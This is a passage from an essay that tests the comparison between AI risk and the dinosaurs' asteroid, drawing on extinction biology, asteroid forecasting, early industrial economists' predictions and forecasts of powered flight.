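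The best biological support for this claim comes from the paleontologist Raup (1994), who argues in *The role of extinction in evolution* that a widespread species is likely to die out only under a stress so rare that the species has never experienced it, and so could not have adapted to it by natural selection. Selection adapts species to stresses that recur often enough. If droughts come every few decades, traits that help animals survive them will spread. If a disaster comes once in a hundred million years, the survivors may carry some useful trait, but millions of generations will pass before it is useful again. If the trait takes any resources to maintain, their descendants will probably lose it in the meantime.

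In *Defending the Only Home That We Have Ever Known* (2016), the physicist Mark Boslough gives average intervals between impacts of various sizes. The last column below shows the 300,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed divided by each interval.

| Asteroid diameter | Effect | Average interval | Expected number during the history of *Homo sapiens* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 m | Local damage | 200 years | 1,500 |
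| 50 m | Local destruction | 2,000 years | 150 |
| 140 m | Regional destruction | 20,000 years | 15 |
| 600 m | Continental destruction | 200,000 years | 1.5 |
| 1 km | Global destruction | 700,000 years | 0.4 |
| 10 km | Mass extinction | 100 million years | 0.003 |

Species last about four million years on average, according to *Clues to Extinction of the Species* (1991), a Los Angeles Times review of Raup's book on extinction. A typical species therefore has about a 4% chance of ever experiencing a 10-kilometre asteroid impact, and no chance to adapt to a series of them. Our species has probably lived through a dozen or more impacts from 140-metre asteroids, but most hit oceans or empty land, so they could hardly have shaped human instincts.

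Estimates of how often the largest asteroids hit Earth are rough. Boslough puts impacts by 5-kilometre objects about 30 million years apart, while Nautilus' *Humans Could Go the Way of the Dinosaurs* (2023) gives one every 6 million years for objects over three miles (about 5 kilometres) across. The argument holds with either figure. It also applies to industry, which is too recent to have shaped human brains, so if people can foresee technological change at all, they must use abilities that evolved for something else.

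### What writers mean by the comparison

Most writers who compare AI with an asteroid are making a different point. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2023) imagines that astronomers have found an asteroid, and that half of them give it at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, poses a similar danger, and that people are responding with denial and mockery. He complains that they ignore a forecast, which presupposes that someone could make one. He does list the difficulty of forecasting exponential change as one innocent explanation for this denial. His example of rhinos, which could not have predicted that humans would wipe them out, is closer to the dinosaurs' position.

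The computer scientist Stuart Russell also uses an asteroid with a known impact date in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He argues that if one were due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take. His argument is about how long it takes to prepare for a danger, and it would apply equally to a species with perfect foresight.

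Campanella (2024), in Project Syndicate's *Which AI Risks Matter?*, says that an intelligence able to marginalize humanity is as plausible as a future asteroid strike. *L'intelligenza artificiale fa paura (a volte) anche a chi la costruisce*, in the Italian newspaper Domani, likens AI to an asteroid because both are possible threats whose probability is hard to estimate, unlike that of climate change or nuclear war. This is mostly wrong about asteroids. Boslough puts the chance of a global catastrophe from an impact this century at about 0.0005%, while his figure for climate change, "up to" 2%, is much vaguer.

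In *Artificial superintelligence beyond our control poses great risk*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2021) uses the dinosaurs' asteroid as an example of a natural risk, in contrast to the risks people create through technology. He is reviewing a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in ten from AI and one in a million from asteroids and comets. Acemoglu considers superintelligence unlikely any time soon, and he attributes the harm AI already does to choices made by a small group of people in large technology companies.

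None of these writers argues that evolution left people unable to foresee technological change in the way it left dinosaurs unable to foresee the asteroid impact. A post on the Cambridge Blog comes fairly close, but it is about climate. It links people's reluctance to face a dangerous climate to the fate of dominant species, which thrive in an unchanging environment and die out when that environment suddenly changes. Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, published in September 2026, list AI beside killer asteroids and blame an "innate human difficulty" in putting such threats into perspective. But James Hammitt, the risk analyst they quote, says that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. That bias would make people overreact to a new technology, whereas the evolutionary argument predicts that they will fail to see it coming.

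### Who survived the last great impact

If selection could not prepare species for the impact 66 million years ago, survival might have been pure luck. In an earlier paper with the subtitle "bad genes or bad luck?", Raup (1981), in *Extinction*, tested this idea on the trilobites, which made up about three quarters of the fossil species known from the Cambrian and were extinct 350 million years after that period began. Suppose every species has the same small chance μ, per million years, of splitting in two, and the same chance of dying out. A group that starts with *a* species will then have disappeared after *t* million years with probability

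(μ*t* / (1 + μ*t*))^*a*

Raup took μ as 0.09, which corresponds to an average species lasting 11.1 million years, and *a* as 6,000. With *t* at 350, the probability is about 1 in 10^81, so the trilobites almost certainly did not die out by chance. He also tried a model in which occasional catastrophes killed species at random, but it didn't fit what was then known either. He acknowledged that the estimates of past diversity might be wrong, but if they were right, some species were more likely to go extinct than others.

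*Mass extinctions and macroevolution* (Jablonski 2005) reviews evidence, much of it from Jablonski's own 1986 work, that the traits that protect animals in normal times stop protecting them in a mass extinction. In the Late Cretaceous, genera (groups of related species) of clams and snails tended to last longer if they contained many species and if most of those species were widespread. Neither property made a detectable difference in the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous. Burrowing clams such as cockles had outlasted surface-dwellers such as scallops for 140 million years, but this advantage also disappeared.

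Shortly before the asteroid impact, many lineages of snails and sea urchins were independently evolving larvae that did not feed on plankton. Having such larvae did not affect which lineages survived, but more lineages began evolving them afterwards. The ordinary selection pressures had returned, and surviving the impact had not left these lineages better adapted to survive another.

A genus that lived in many parts of the world was often more likely to survive, even if each of its species had a small range. Jablonski concludes that survival was neither strictly random nor closely tied to the traits that natural selection had been refining.

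Later work mostly supports this view but weakens the exception. *How predictable are mass extinction events?* (2023) reports that geographic range and number of species were the main influences on a genus's survival through most of the fossil record, except during mass extinctions. *Reduced strength and increased variability of extinction selectivity during mass extinctions* (2023) finds that range mattered less in mass extinctions than at other times, and that the traits that helped varied more from group to group. *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera* (2026) describes a model that combines both of Raup's alternatives. Each genus has a fixed toughness, but a random factor moves it up or down the ranking at every extinction, and the lowest-ranked genera die out. The model fits the fossils well with an intermediate amount of luck, so that toughness improves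 a genus's chances but doesn't guarantee its survival.

The usual account is that small land animals with modest needs survived. According to The Conversation, turtles and snakes could go for months without food, and the surviving mammals and alligators ate whatever they could find. Burrows and water would have sheltered animals from the heat of falling debris, which Boslough compares to an oven. But Jablonski warns against picking a single cause. Small land animals also tended to have large populations and wide ranges, and many of the survivors lived in fresh water, where food chains could run on dead matter, so it is hard to say which of these saved them. None of these animals had acquired its advantages in order to survive an asteroid; a turtle's slow metabolism, for example, already helped it through ordinary lean seasons and happened to be useful after the impact.

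This kind of luck matters for the comparison with people, because an ability that evolved for one purpose can happen to help in a situation that played no part in its evolution. In humans, the obvious candidate is the ability to reason and pass on knowledge.

### How people learned to foresee impacts

Boslough asks what would have happened if the dinosaurs had had a "VelociKepler" and a "SaurIsaacNewton". The planets and asteroids obeyed the same laws 66 million years ago as they do now, so a dinosaur with a telescope and some mathematics could have worked out that the impact was coming.

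Kepler and Newton had explained how bodies orbit the Sun by the end of the seventeenth century, but humans took much longer to recognize the danger of asteroid impacts. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and two chemists, Frank Asaro and Helen Michel, published measurements of iridium in the thin layer of clay that marks the end of the Cretaceous. Iridium is rare in Earth's crust and much more common in meteorites. They had hoped to use it to estimate how long the clay took to settle, but they found far too much, about 30 times the background level at a site in Italy and 160 times at one in Denmark. They concluded that an asteroid about 10 kilometres across had struck the planet. Raup (1986), in *Mass Extinction*, called the evidence linking impact to extinction strong but still in need of confirmation. In 1991 geologists identified a buried crater of the right age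 at Chicxulub in Mexico.

People thus learned about the danger of asteroid impacts from a catastrophe that no human had witnessed. This is an exception to Bostrom's worry that a species cannot learn by trial and error from a disaster that ends it, because this disaster ended other species.

In March 1993 astronomers discovered the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 orbiting Jupiter, already broken into about twenty pieces, and soon calculated that it would hit the planet. People watched the pieces strike in July 1994, and Boslough credits the impacts with changing both scientific and public opinion.

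Researchers can estimate how often asteroids hit Earth by dating craters, or by counting the asteroids that cross Earth's orbit and multiplying by each one's average chance of hitting. About a thousand near-Earth objects are more than a kilometre wide. If one hits every 700,000 years, each has about a 1 in 700 million chance of hitting Earth in a given year.

In 1994 Clark Chapman and David Morrison combined such rates with estimates of how many people each size of impact would kill. They calculated an average of a few thousand deaths a year, although no one is known to have died in an impact. Rare, enormous impacts account for almost all of this average. For example, an impact that kills a hundred million people once in a million years adds a hundred deaths a year. According to Boslough, their analysis led directly to the Spaceguard Survey, whose goal was to find 90% of the near-Earth objects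 over a kilometre wide. By 2016 astronomers had passed that goal, and the estimated average had fallen to about a hundred deaths a year.

The estimated risk fell because observers knew more about the asteroids, whose orbits had not changed. Boslough explains that an object in a fixed orbit either will hit Earth or won't, so its true probability of impact is one or zero. Any probability in between reflects observers' uncertainty.

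Coverage of smaller objects is much worse. In 2005 the United States Congress told NASA to find objects more than 140 metres wide, which could destroy a large city. Nautilus reports that the mandate came without funding and that by early 2023 astronomers had identified less than a third of the threatening objects. NASA's own counts are higher but were still somewhat under half in 2025. In 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded without warning over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. Telescopes could not detect it because it approached from the direction of the sun.

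Astronomers can predict an impact precisely when they spot the object in time. On 6 October 2008 they found 2008 TC3, a rock a few metres wide, 19 hours before it reached Earth. They calculated the time of impact to the nearest second and the place to the nearest kilometre, and Sudanese students later used the orbit to find the fragments in the desert.

### The scare over 2024 YR4

Early forecasts of an asteroid impact can change sharply as more observations come in, as they did for the asteroid 2024 YR4. A telescope in Chile discovered it on 27 December 2024. It was probably 40 to 90 metres wide, and early calculations put its chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032 at about 1%. On 18 February 2025 NASA raised the figure to 3.1%, the highest it had ever given for an object of that size or larger. Within a week the estimate had fallen to a few thousandths of a percent.

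Careful forecasting often makes the estimated chance of an impact rise and then fall sharply, which can look like a panic followed by a retraction. Suppose the possible paths cover a strip 100 Earth-widths across, all equally likely, with Earth somewhere inside. The chance of a hit is 1%. If better data shrink the strip to 32 widths and Earth is still inside, the chance rises to about 3%. Once the strip no longer includes Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing. Most alarms of this kind end that way, because most asteroids miss. In those cases, anyone who extrapolated the rising percentage would be badly wrong, because the rise came from more precise measurements and not from a change in the asteroid's path.

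NASA has also tested whether people could act on a worse forecast. On 26 September 2022 it crashed the DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, Didymos. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit from 11 hours and 55 minutes to 11 hours and 23 minutes. NASA had set the minimum for success at a change of 73 seconds. Later measurements revised the change from 32 minutes to 33.

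The engineers had been sure they would hit Dimorphos but much less sure how far it would move, because that depended on how much debris the impact threw off, which pushed the asteroid in the opposite direction. Nautilus cautions that the method might not work on an asteroid with a different composition. The method also needs years of warning, so that a tiny change in speed has time to make the asteroid miss Earth.

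### Orbits and technologies

People successfully tested asteroid deflection 42 years after the Alvarez paper, so a species can learn to foresee an event that natural selection did not prepare it for. Whether people can do the same for technology depends on what made the asteroid problem so tractable.

Humans can predict asteroid impacts mainly because orbits obey known laws. According to Nautilus, tracking an asteroid for a few days or weeks is often enough to predict its path for decades, until small gravitational tugs and uneven heating by the sun add up. Forecasters have no comparable law for how fast a technology will improve. Even Moore's law depended on ever-rising research spending, so anyone who extends a trend in computing has to assume that whatever drove it will continue.

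Asteroid researchers also have a long record of impacts to study in craters, and they can test their methods every clear night by predicting where an object will be and then checking. Forecasters of technology have far fewer precedents. Hanson's history of the world economy contains only a handful of changes in the growth rate over two million years. Someone who predicts the effects of a new machine forty years ahead may see only one such prediction tested in their career, and the question may have changed by then.

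A forecast about technology can help bring about or prevent what it describes, because people respond to it, as happened in nuclear physics. Investors fund what they expect to work, and a government that expects a weapon may build it first or try to ban it. An asteroid doesn't respond to predictions, though since DART people could prevent an impact that had been forecast. Even so, astronomers can still work out where an asteroid will go if nobody intervenes. Technology has no such baseline, because it doesn't develop unless people work on it.

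This difference also gives people an advantage over the dinosaurs, because those who make a technology can see its prototypes and budgets before anyone else and can change their plans. Writing about climate change, Boslough says, "We are the asteroid." Applied to technology, his remark undermines the comparison with helpless animals. The outcome still isn't easy to foresee, because thousands of people with different aims make a technology and none of them controls what the others do.

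Even for asteroids, predicting when an impact will happen is much easier than predicting its effects. Boslough says that the size at which an impact would cause a global catastrophe is poorly known and depends on where the asteroid lands. Researchers once estimated the 1908 explosion over Tunguska in Siberia at 10 to 20 megatons, but later simulations reduced the estimate to between 3 and 5. If the effects of an impact are this uncertain, a forecaster who correctly predicts the date of an invention may still have little idea how it will affect society.

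The comparison is right about evolution, which prepared the dinosaurs for an asteroid no better than it prepared people for industry. But it does not show that people cannot foresee fast technological change, because the dinosaurs lacked the science to foresee the asteroid, and people have science. The success of planetary defence is still only weak evidence that people can foresee technology, since astronomers had physical laws and a large record of observations, and asteroids do not react to predictions.

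## What contemporaries foresaw during the Industrial Revolution

Between 1776 and the early 1820s, while Britain was becoming the first industrial country, the first economists published predictions that growth would stop. They based these predictions on laws they thought they had found for the wealth of nations, comparable to the laws of orbits that let astronomers foresee an impact.

### The stationary state

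Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo all expected economies to end in what Ricardo called the stationary state, where output and population stop growing and most people live near subsistence. According to the History of Economic Thought website, Ricardo's school considered this state inevitable, though trade and technical progress might postpone it.

The historian E. A. Wrigley's *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010) explains why. Production needs labour, capital and land, and only the first two can increase. Almost everything people made came from the land in some way. More cloth required more sheep pasture, and more iron required more woodland for fuel. Growth therefore pushed farmers onto worse soil, or made them work the old soil harder, and each extra worker added less than the one before. Profits fell until nobody had a reason to invest.

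Smith wrote in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that England's wealth had been growing since Henry VIII, and that it seemed to be "going on faster and faster". He judged this largely from interest rates, since he had no figures for national output. The legal maximum had fallen from 10% under Henry VIII to 5% under Queen Anne, which he took as a sign that capital was becoming plentiful. By the same reasoning, he thought Holland, whose government borrowed at 2%, was close to the limit of its wealth. He thought perhaps no country had reached that limit yet, and he did not say when one would.

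Malthus, in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), asked whether humanity would advance "with accelerated velocity" or face "perpetual oscillation" between happiness and misery. He argued for oscillation with a calculation for Britain. The population of the United States had doubled in 25 years, so he assumed an unchecked population would double every 25 years. He thought food production could at best increase by the same amount every 25 years.

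| Years after 1798 | Unchecked population (millions) | People the island could feed (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 25 | 14 | 14 |
| 50 | 28 | 21 |
| 75 | 56 | 28 |
| 100 | 112 | 35 |

Malthus understood exponential population growth, which participants in the number-series experiments struggled to grasp. He assumed that food production would grow only linearly because of a belief about soil.

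The population of Great Britain grew about 3.5-fold between the censuses of 1801 and 1901, less than the fivefold growth in food that Malthus had called "certainly far beyond the truth". By 1901, Britain imported more than half of its food. Malthus's real mistake was to assume that population growth would absorb every gain. Income per head more than doubled over the century, and from the 1870s couples had fewer children as they grew richer.

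Ricardo worked out how population growth affects profits in *On Profits*, a chapter of his *Principles of Political Economy* (first edition 1817). In his example, ten men on good land grow 180 quarters of wheat, which sell for £720. As population grows, farmers have to use poorer land, where ten men grow less. The price of wheat rises to cover the extra labour, and wages have to rise too so that workers can afford food. Landlords take the surplus from the better land as rent, so farmers everywhere still have £720 to divide between wages and profit, and profits fall as wages rise.

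| Wheat grown by ten men on the worst land in use | Price per quarter | Wages | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 180 quarters | £4 | £240 | £480 |
| 160 quarters | £4 10s | £255 | £465 |
| 140 quarters | £5 2s 10d | £274 | £446 |
| 36 quarters | £20 | £720 | nothing |

He adds that investment would stop long before the last row, and admits that he chose the numbers "at random" to illustrate the principle.

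Ricardo wrote that improvements in machinery and farming check the fall in profits "at repeated intervals". But his model has no rate of improvement to compare with the rate at which land gets worse, so it can't show which would prevail. In the same chapter he wrote that iron and copper would not become more expensive along with wheat, because they contain nothing grown on the surface of the earth. This was an important exception to the rule that everything came from the land, but it did not change his conclusion, because wages still depended on food.

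British wheat cost about 97 shillings a quarter in 1817 and about 23 in 1894, after railways and steamships had opened the American prairies to British buyers. Other prices had fallen too, but by much less.

Coal removed the other constraint, which was the land needed to grow wood for fuel. As a rule of thumb, the wood that an acre grows in a year gives about as much heat as a ton of coal. In 1854 British miners dug about 65 million tons, so replacing that coal with wood would have taken more than the 57 million acres in Great Britain. Wrigley therefore thinks historians should focus less on how growth started and more on why it did not stop, as it always had before.

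### What the data could have shown

National accounts did not exist when the three economists wrote, but historians have since reconstructed them. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published estimates in which British income per head began to grow rapidly after 1780. Nick Crafts revised these estimates in 1985, mainly by giving less weight to the few industries that grew fastest.

| Period | Deane and Cole, growth per head a year | Crafts, growth per head a year |
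| --- | --- | --- |
| 1760–1780 | −0.04% | 0.01% |
| 1780–1801 | 1.08% | 0.35% |
| 1801–1831 | 1.61% | 0.52% |

Income per head doubled between 1760 and 1831 according to older figures, but rose by about a quarter according to Crafts's. Later reconstructions differ in detail, but they all show slow growth.

If Smith had had Crafts's table in 1776 and extrapolated the trend, he would have expected no growth per head. Average income rose by less than 8% between 1780 and 1801, and even that was hard to notice because harvests varied so much. The price of wheat more than doubled between 1798 and 1800. Workers saw even less improvement. Charles Feinstein estimated in 1998 that the living standard of the average British working-class family improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s.

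People didn't know the size of the population either. Malthus's seven million was a guess, and the first census, three years later, counted about 10.5 million in Great Britain. Before the census, writers disputed whether the population was growing or shrinking.

Wrigley writes that an ordinary man in the 1790s would have been astonished to learn that he was living through a revolution more important than the French one. He adds in a later chapter, *The classical economists* (2016), that the term "industrial revolution" became common only towards the end of the nineteenth century. But the economist Donald Harris, in *The Classical Theory of Economic Growth*, thinks that Smith, Malthus and Ricardo were almost certainly impressed by the changes around them.

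They are probably both right, because the growth was concentrated in a few places. Customs officers recorded about 7 million pounds of raw cotton imports in 1780, 50 million in 1800 and 250 million in 1830, doubling roughly every ten years. Anyone who read the customs returns could see exponential growth in one industry. To foresee the modern economy, a reader in 1800 would also have had to guess, without evidence from the returns, that the rest of the economy would follow.

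The classical economists' failure to foresee the acceleration is poor evidence of a defect in human minds. The acceleration had barely begun, and a modern statistician with their data would probably have missed it too.

### Three people who expected growth to continue

In his *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*, written in 1793 and 1794, the French mathematician Condorcet argued that if people can predict natural events from laws they have observed, they can also predict the broad course of history from its past. He expected knowledge to keep growing, better methods to produce more food from the same land, and medicine and better living conditions to lengthen human life with no limit that anyone could specify.

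Condorcet had considered overpopulation, but he placed it far in the future and thought people would have learned to limit births by then. Malthus complained that writers of this kind always put the difficulty at an "almost immeasurable distance". He also attacked the extrapolation itself, arguing that improvement can have a limit even if nobody can say where it is. Breeders of Leicestershire sheep wanted small heads and legs, and could make them a little smaller in each generation. Nobody could say where this would stop, but Malthus was certain that the head would never be as small as a rat's.

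Malthus's argument is a good one and applies to every S-curve, but it can't be used to work out how far away the limit is. Life expectancy at birth in England was under 40 when he wrote, and in the United Kingdom it is now about 81. Most of the increase came from preventing early deaths, and very few people still live past 110, so Malthus was closer to the truth about the maximum human lifespan than about the average. Condorcet was right about the direction of change, but he gave no dates or rates. He also expected growing knowledge to bring peace and equality between nations.

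Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers, ended *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832) with a chapter on the future. He thought that knowledge, unlike land, yields increasing returns, because each discovery opens up a larger field for the next. He accepted that coal might run out and proposed substitutes, including the tides and Iceland's volcanic heat, which he imagined Icelanders exporting as liquefied gas. Iceland now does something similar by exporting aluminium smelted with hydroelectric and geothermal power. Babbage was much worse at forecasting his own work. In 1823 he expected to finish his first calculating engine in about three years, but he never finished it.

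The historian and politician Thomas Macaulay made the most easily checked forecasts, in an essay published in January 1830. He was reviewing a book by the poet Robert Southey, who thought manufacturing was ruining the country. Macaulay replied that people had predicted ruin many times before. A national debt of £50 million had alarmed Jonathan Swift, and one of £240 million had alarmed the statesmen of 1783, yet the country had kept getting richer. Macaulay thought that Parliament in 1720 would have dismissed a description of the England of 1830 as fantasy, and that people in 1830 would react the same way to a true account of 1930. He then described 1930 himself, while denying that he was prophesying.

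| Macaulay's picture of 1930 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Fifty million people in "these islands" | About 49 million, including all of Ireland |
| Better food, clothes and housing | Yes; income per head was about three times as high |
| Sussex richer than the richest parts of Yorkshire were in 1830 | Almost certainly |
| Farming up to the top of Ben Nevis | No |
| Machines based on undiscovered principles in every house | Partly; about a third of homes had electricity |
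| No roads except railways, and no travel except by steam | No; Britain had about a million private cars |
| The debt of 1830 payable in a year or two | Yes; it was about equal to one year's government revenue |

Macaulay's population forecast was right partly by luck, because his errors for Ireland and Great Britain cancelled out. Famine and emigration roughly halved Ireland's population after 1830, while Great Britain's almost tripled. His forecast about machines was more than luck. He was right that the important principles were still unknown, since Michael Faraday discovered the principle behind the electric generator in 1831. Macaulay's worst errors came from extending current technology too far. Writing three months after Stephenson's *Rocket* won the locomotive trials at Rainhill, he assumed that steam would replace everything else.

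In *Faster Than Life*, the computer scientist Gregory Rawlins claims that nobody correctly foresaw the changes in transport that began in the 1820s. Macaulay is a partial exception, since he expected railways to spread across the country when hardly any existed. But Rawlins is right that nobody foresaw the consequences. Railway supporters predicted that horses would no longer be needed. Trains did put long-distance stagecoaches out of business, but passengers and goods still had to reach the stations, so cities needed more horses than ever. Demand for horses in British cities did not peak until 1901. Rawlins thinks a few people can foresee the car, which is a carriage without a horse, but that suburbs and traffic jams are much harder to foresee because the forecaster first has to imagine millions of cars.

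Macaulay was also too optimistic about the near future. He relied on falling death rates as his best evidence that industry was good for people, but national life expectancy then hardly rose for about forty years, and in the largest industrial cities it fell during the 1830s. Southey's complaints about the manufacturing towns described the next generation better than Macaulay's optimism did.

### Jevons and the limits of coal

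Official records of British coal output began in 1854. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons used these statistics to calculate that output was growing by about 3.5% a year, and he projected that rate forward from the 83.6 million tons of 1861.

| Year | Jevons's projection (million tons) | Actual British output (million tons) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1871 | 118 | 117 |
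| 1881 | 166 | 154 |
| 1891 | 235 | 185 |
| 1901 | 331 | 219 |
| 1911 | 467 | 272 |
| 1961 | 2,608 | about 190 |

The projection was almost exact after ten years, about 70% too high after fifty and nearly fourteen times too high after a hundred. Output peaked in 1913 at 287 million tons.

Jevons calculated that Britain would use more than 100 billion tons of coal over the next century if consumption kept growing at the same rate. The geologist Edward Hull had estimated that only about 83 billion tons lay within 4,000 feet of the surface, so Jevons concluded that growth had to slow within a hundred years. He expected mines to become deeper and coal more expensive long before it ran out, and industry to shift to countries with more coal, above all the United States. American coal output overtook British output in 1899.

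Jevons foresaw the slowdown and one of its consequences, but he was wrong about its effect on Britain because he had considered petroleum and other substitutes and dismissed them. British coal output stopped growing with a great deal of coal still in the ground, and British incomes kept rising. Jevons had repeated Ricardo's reasoning with coal in place of land, and in both cases the limit was real but people found ways around it.

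### Henry Adams's law of acceleration

The American historian Henry Adams, by contrast, trusted his extrapolation. In "A Law of Acceleration", a chapter of *The Education of Henry Adams* that he dated 1904, he measured progress by the power people got from coal. He estimated that this power had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, partly because engines improved to get three or four times as much work out of each ton. He expected Americans alive in the year 2000 to control unlimited power.

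A doubling every ten years is steady exponential growth of about 7% a year, so despite its title the chapter does not describe accelerating growth in the strict sense. A century of such growth would have multiplied the world's useful power about a thousandfold, whereas the world's use of fossil fuels grew about sixteenfold between 1900 and 2000. More efficient machines and other energy sources narrow the gap but don't come close to closing it.

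In a 1909 essay, Adams proposed a law of accelerating change. He divided history into phases, each lasting the square root of the number of years in the one before. The mechanical phase had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The electric phase would therefore last about 17 years, and the next phase about four, bringing human thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. He added that if the mechanical phase ran for another hundred years, the end would come in about 2025. Nobody can say within a century when a "mechanical phase" ends, and moving that boundary by a century moves the final date by slightly more, so the formula cannot fix the date as precisely as it appears to.

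Adams had made a better forecast in 1862 without a formula. After hearing of the first battle between ironclad warships, he wrote to his brother that science might one day let humanity kill itself by blowing up the world.

### Theory, data and extrapolation

Condorcet thought knowledge set the pace of progress, while Malthus thought land did. They wrote within five years of each other and knew much the same facts, so data cannot explain their disagreement. Ricardo and Macaulay disagreed in a similar way. Ricardo died in 1823, less than seven years before Macaulay's essay, and the figures from the years between were not good enough to settle the question.

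Better data helped Jevons, who could calculate a growth rate where Smith had to rely on interest rates. But with ten years of good data, Jevons could project accurately for only about ten years. To project further, he needed to know what would replace coal.

Extrapolation helped Macaulay and misled Adams. Macaulay expected the country to keep getting richer but did not assume a rate, which turned out to be an advantage. If income per head had grown for a century at Crafts's rate for 1801 to 1831, it would have risen by less than 70%, but it actually tripled. Adams extended one series at one rate for a hundred years. Macaulay's forecasts went wrong in the same way when he relied on a particular technology, such as steam.

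Many people wrote about the future in the early nineteenth century, and later readers remember those who, like Macaulay, turned out to be right. His success would be stronger evidence of foresight if he had made similar forecasts for several countries and most of them had come true.

All of these writers had the same evolved brain, so it does not explain why they disagreed. Malthus and Ricardo reached their mistaken conclusions by explicit calculation rather than by intuition, starting from a premise about land that had held for thousands of years. Adams erred by expecting too much change. The best support for the evolutionary argument is Macaulay's remark that although everyone knows improvement has continued up to their own time, "nobody seems to reckon on any improvement during the next generation". But he blamed this on habit, and he corrected it in himself by comparing 1720 with 1830,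 which required only a knowledge of history.

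## Predictions about powered flight and nuclear energy

Macaulay expected the machines of 1930 to depend on principles that nobody had discovered in 1830. Nuclear energy did depend on new principles, and physicists discovered the last of them only four years before the first reactor ran. The aeroplane needed no new principles, although one of the best-known scientists in America was certain that it would. People often cite both inventions as proof that experts can't foresee breakthroughs, usually with a few famous quotations that read differently when they are dated and worded correctly.

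### Powered flight

The astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in *Is the Airship Coming?* (September 1901) that a machine able to carry even one person would require "some new metal or some new force". His main reason was that doubling every dimension of a flying machine increases its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square foot of wing has to hold up twice as much weight. Newcomb concluded that a watchmaker would build the first successful flying machine and that it would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

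The law is correct, but it applies only to larger copies of the same design. Newcomb's claim about the insect was also already wrong when he wrote it, because in 1896 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had flown an unmanned steam-powered model weighing about 25 pounds for more than half a mile over the Potomac.

Wilbur Wright made his own gloomy forecast a few weeks before Newcomb's article appeared. In May 1900 he had opened his first letter to the engineer Octave Chanute by saying he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man", according to Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright*. But the glider that he and his brother Orville tested in the summer of 1901 produced too little lift, and they went home discouraged.

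Wilbur Wright's 1901 prediction about human flight survives in three versions. Accepting a medal in Paris in November 1908, he recalled telling Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, according to Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*. *Not within a Thousand Years*, a page on the 1901 glider, quotes another account by Wilbur, in which he predicted that people would fly some day but that it would "not be within our lifetime". Wilbur was 34 in 1901, so this roughly matches the fifty-year forecast. Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years, and Time magazine printed that version as Wilbur's own words. All three are recollections by people who already knew that humans could fly, and there is no known note of the remark from 1901.

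The forecast guided the brothers for a few weeks at most. They suspected that the published tables of air pressure on wings were wrong. According to *The Beginning of Human Flight*, they built a small wind tunnel that year, tested more than a hundred surfaces over the winter and tabulated the results for about fifty. With their own tables, they could design a wing that produced the lift they had calculated.

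Langley built a full-sized machine first. On 7 October 1903 his assistant Charles Manly took off over the Potomac and crashed straight into the river. Two days later the New York Times published the editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, which says a working machine might take "from one million to ten million years". *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* argues by analogy with natural selection that if a bird with rudimentary wings needs a thousand years to become a good flyer, and one with no wings needs ten thousand, then engineers working with passive matter should need far longer. The tone is mocking, so the figure is hardly a calculation, but the reasoning mistakenly sets the pace of invention by the pace of evolution. Invention can move faster because, as Vinge points out, people can test designs in their heads. They can also test them quickly in experiments, and the Wrights had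 recently tested a hundred wings in a wind tunnel in one winter.

Newcomb returned to the subject on 22 October. He now thought it "quite likely", as Today in Science History quotes him, that the twentieth century would see natural forces that let people fly between continents faster than a bird. He still held that no combination of *known* substances, machines and forces would do it, and he considered this as well demonstrated as any physical fact. When he reprinted the essay in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), after powered flight had been achieved, he changed "quite likely" to the more cautious "not impossible".

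On 8 December Manly crashed again and, according to American Heritage's *The First To Fly* (2024), narrowly escaped drowning for the second time. On 17 December the Wrights made four flights in North Carolina. The longest lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet of ground. *The First To Fly* puts the distance through the air at over half a mile, because the machine was flying into a strong wind.

The Flyer shows where Newcomb's argument failed. He had imagined a flat plate ten feet square, which would have to move at a few hundred feet a second to hold up a man, and he asked how anyone could stop it without being killed. The Wrights used about five times that area, in two curved wings of wood and cloth braced with wire, and flew at around 45 feet a second. Newcomb was right that a flying machine falls if it stops moving, but a pilot can glide down and land while it is still moving.

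By October 1905 the Wright brothers could circle for half an hour at a time, but the press and public still did not know of it. *They Wouldn't Believe*, an account of the reaction, reports that acquaintances who had heard about the flights avoided the subject out of embarrassment, and it attributes part of the disbelief to Newcomb's authority. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the world understood the achievement only in 1909, when Wilbur flew over Manhattan.

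*War and Aerial Ships*, an American newspaper article of August 1891, suggested that flying machines might make navies and land fortifications useless, twelve years before one existed. Chanute knew more about the Wrights' work than almost any other outsider, yet in his 1904 survey for The Popular Science Monthly he expected aeroplanes to be used for sport and perhaps some mail, but not as commercial carriers. Newcomb had thought that even with a great discovery a flying machine could carry only its owner, but Wilbur Wright took up a passenger in May 1908.

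In Paris that November, Wilbur said that the error of 1901 had stopped him from making predictions, but in January he had told Chanute, in the letter *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, that governments would each spend many times $200,000 on flying machines within fifteen years. In 1917 the United States Congress voted $640 million for military aviation in a single act.

### Nuclear energy

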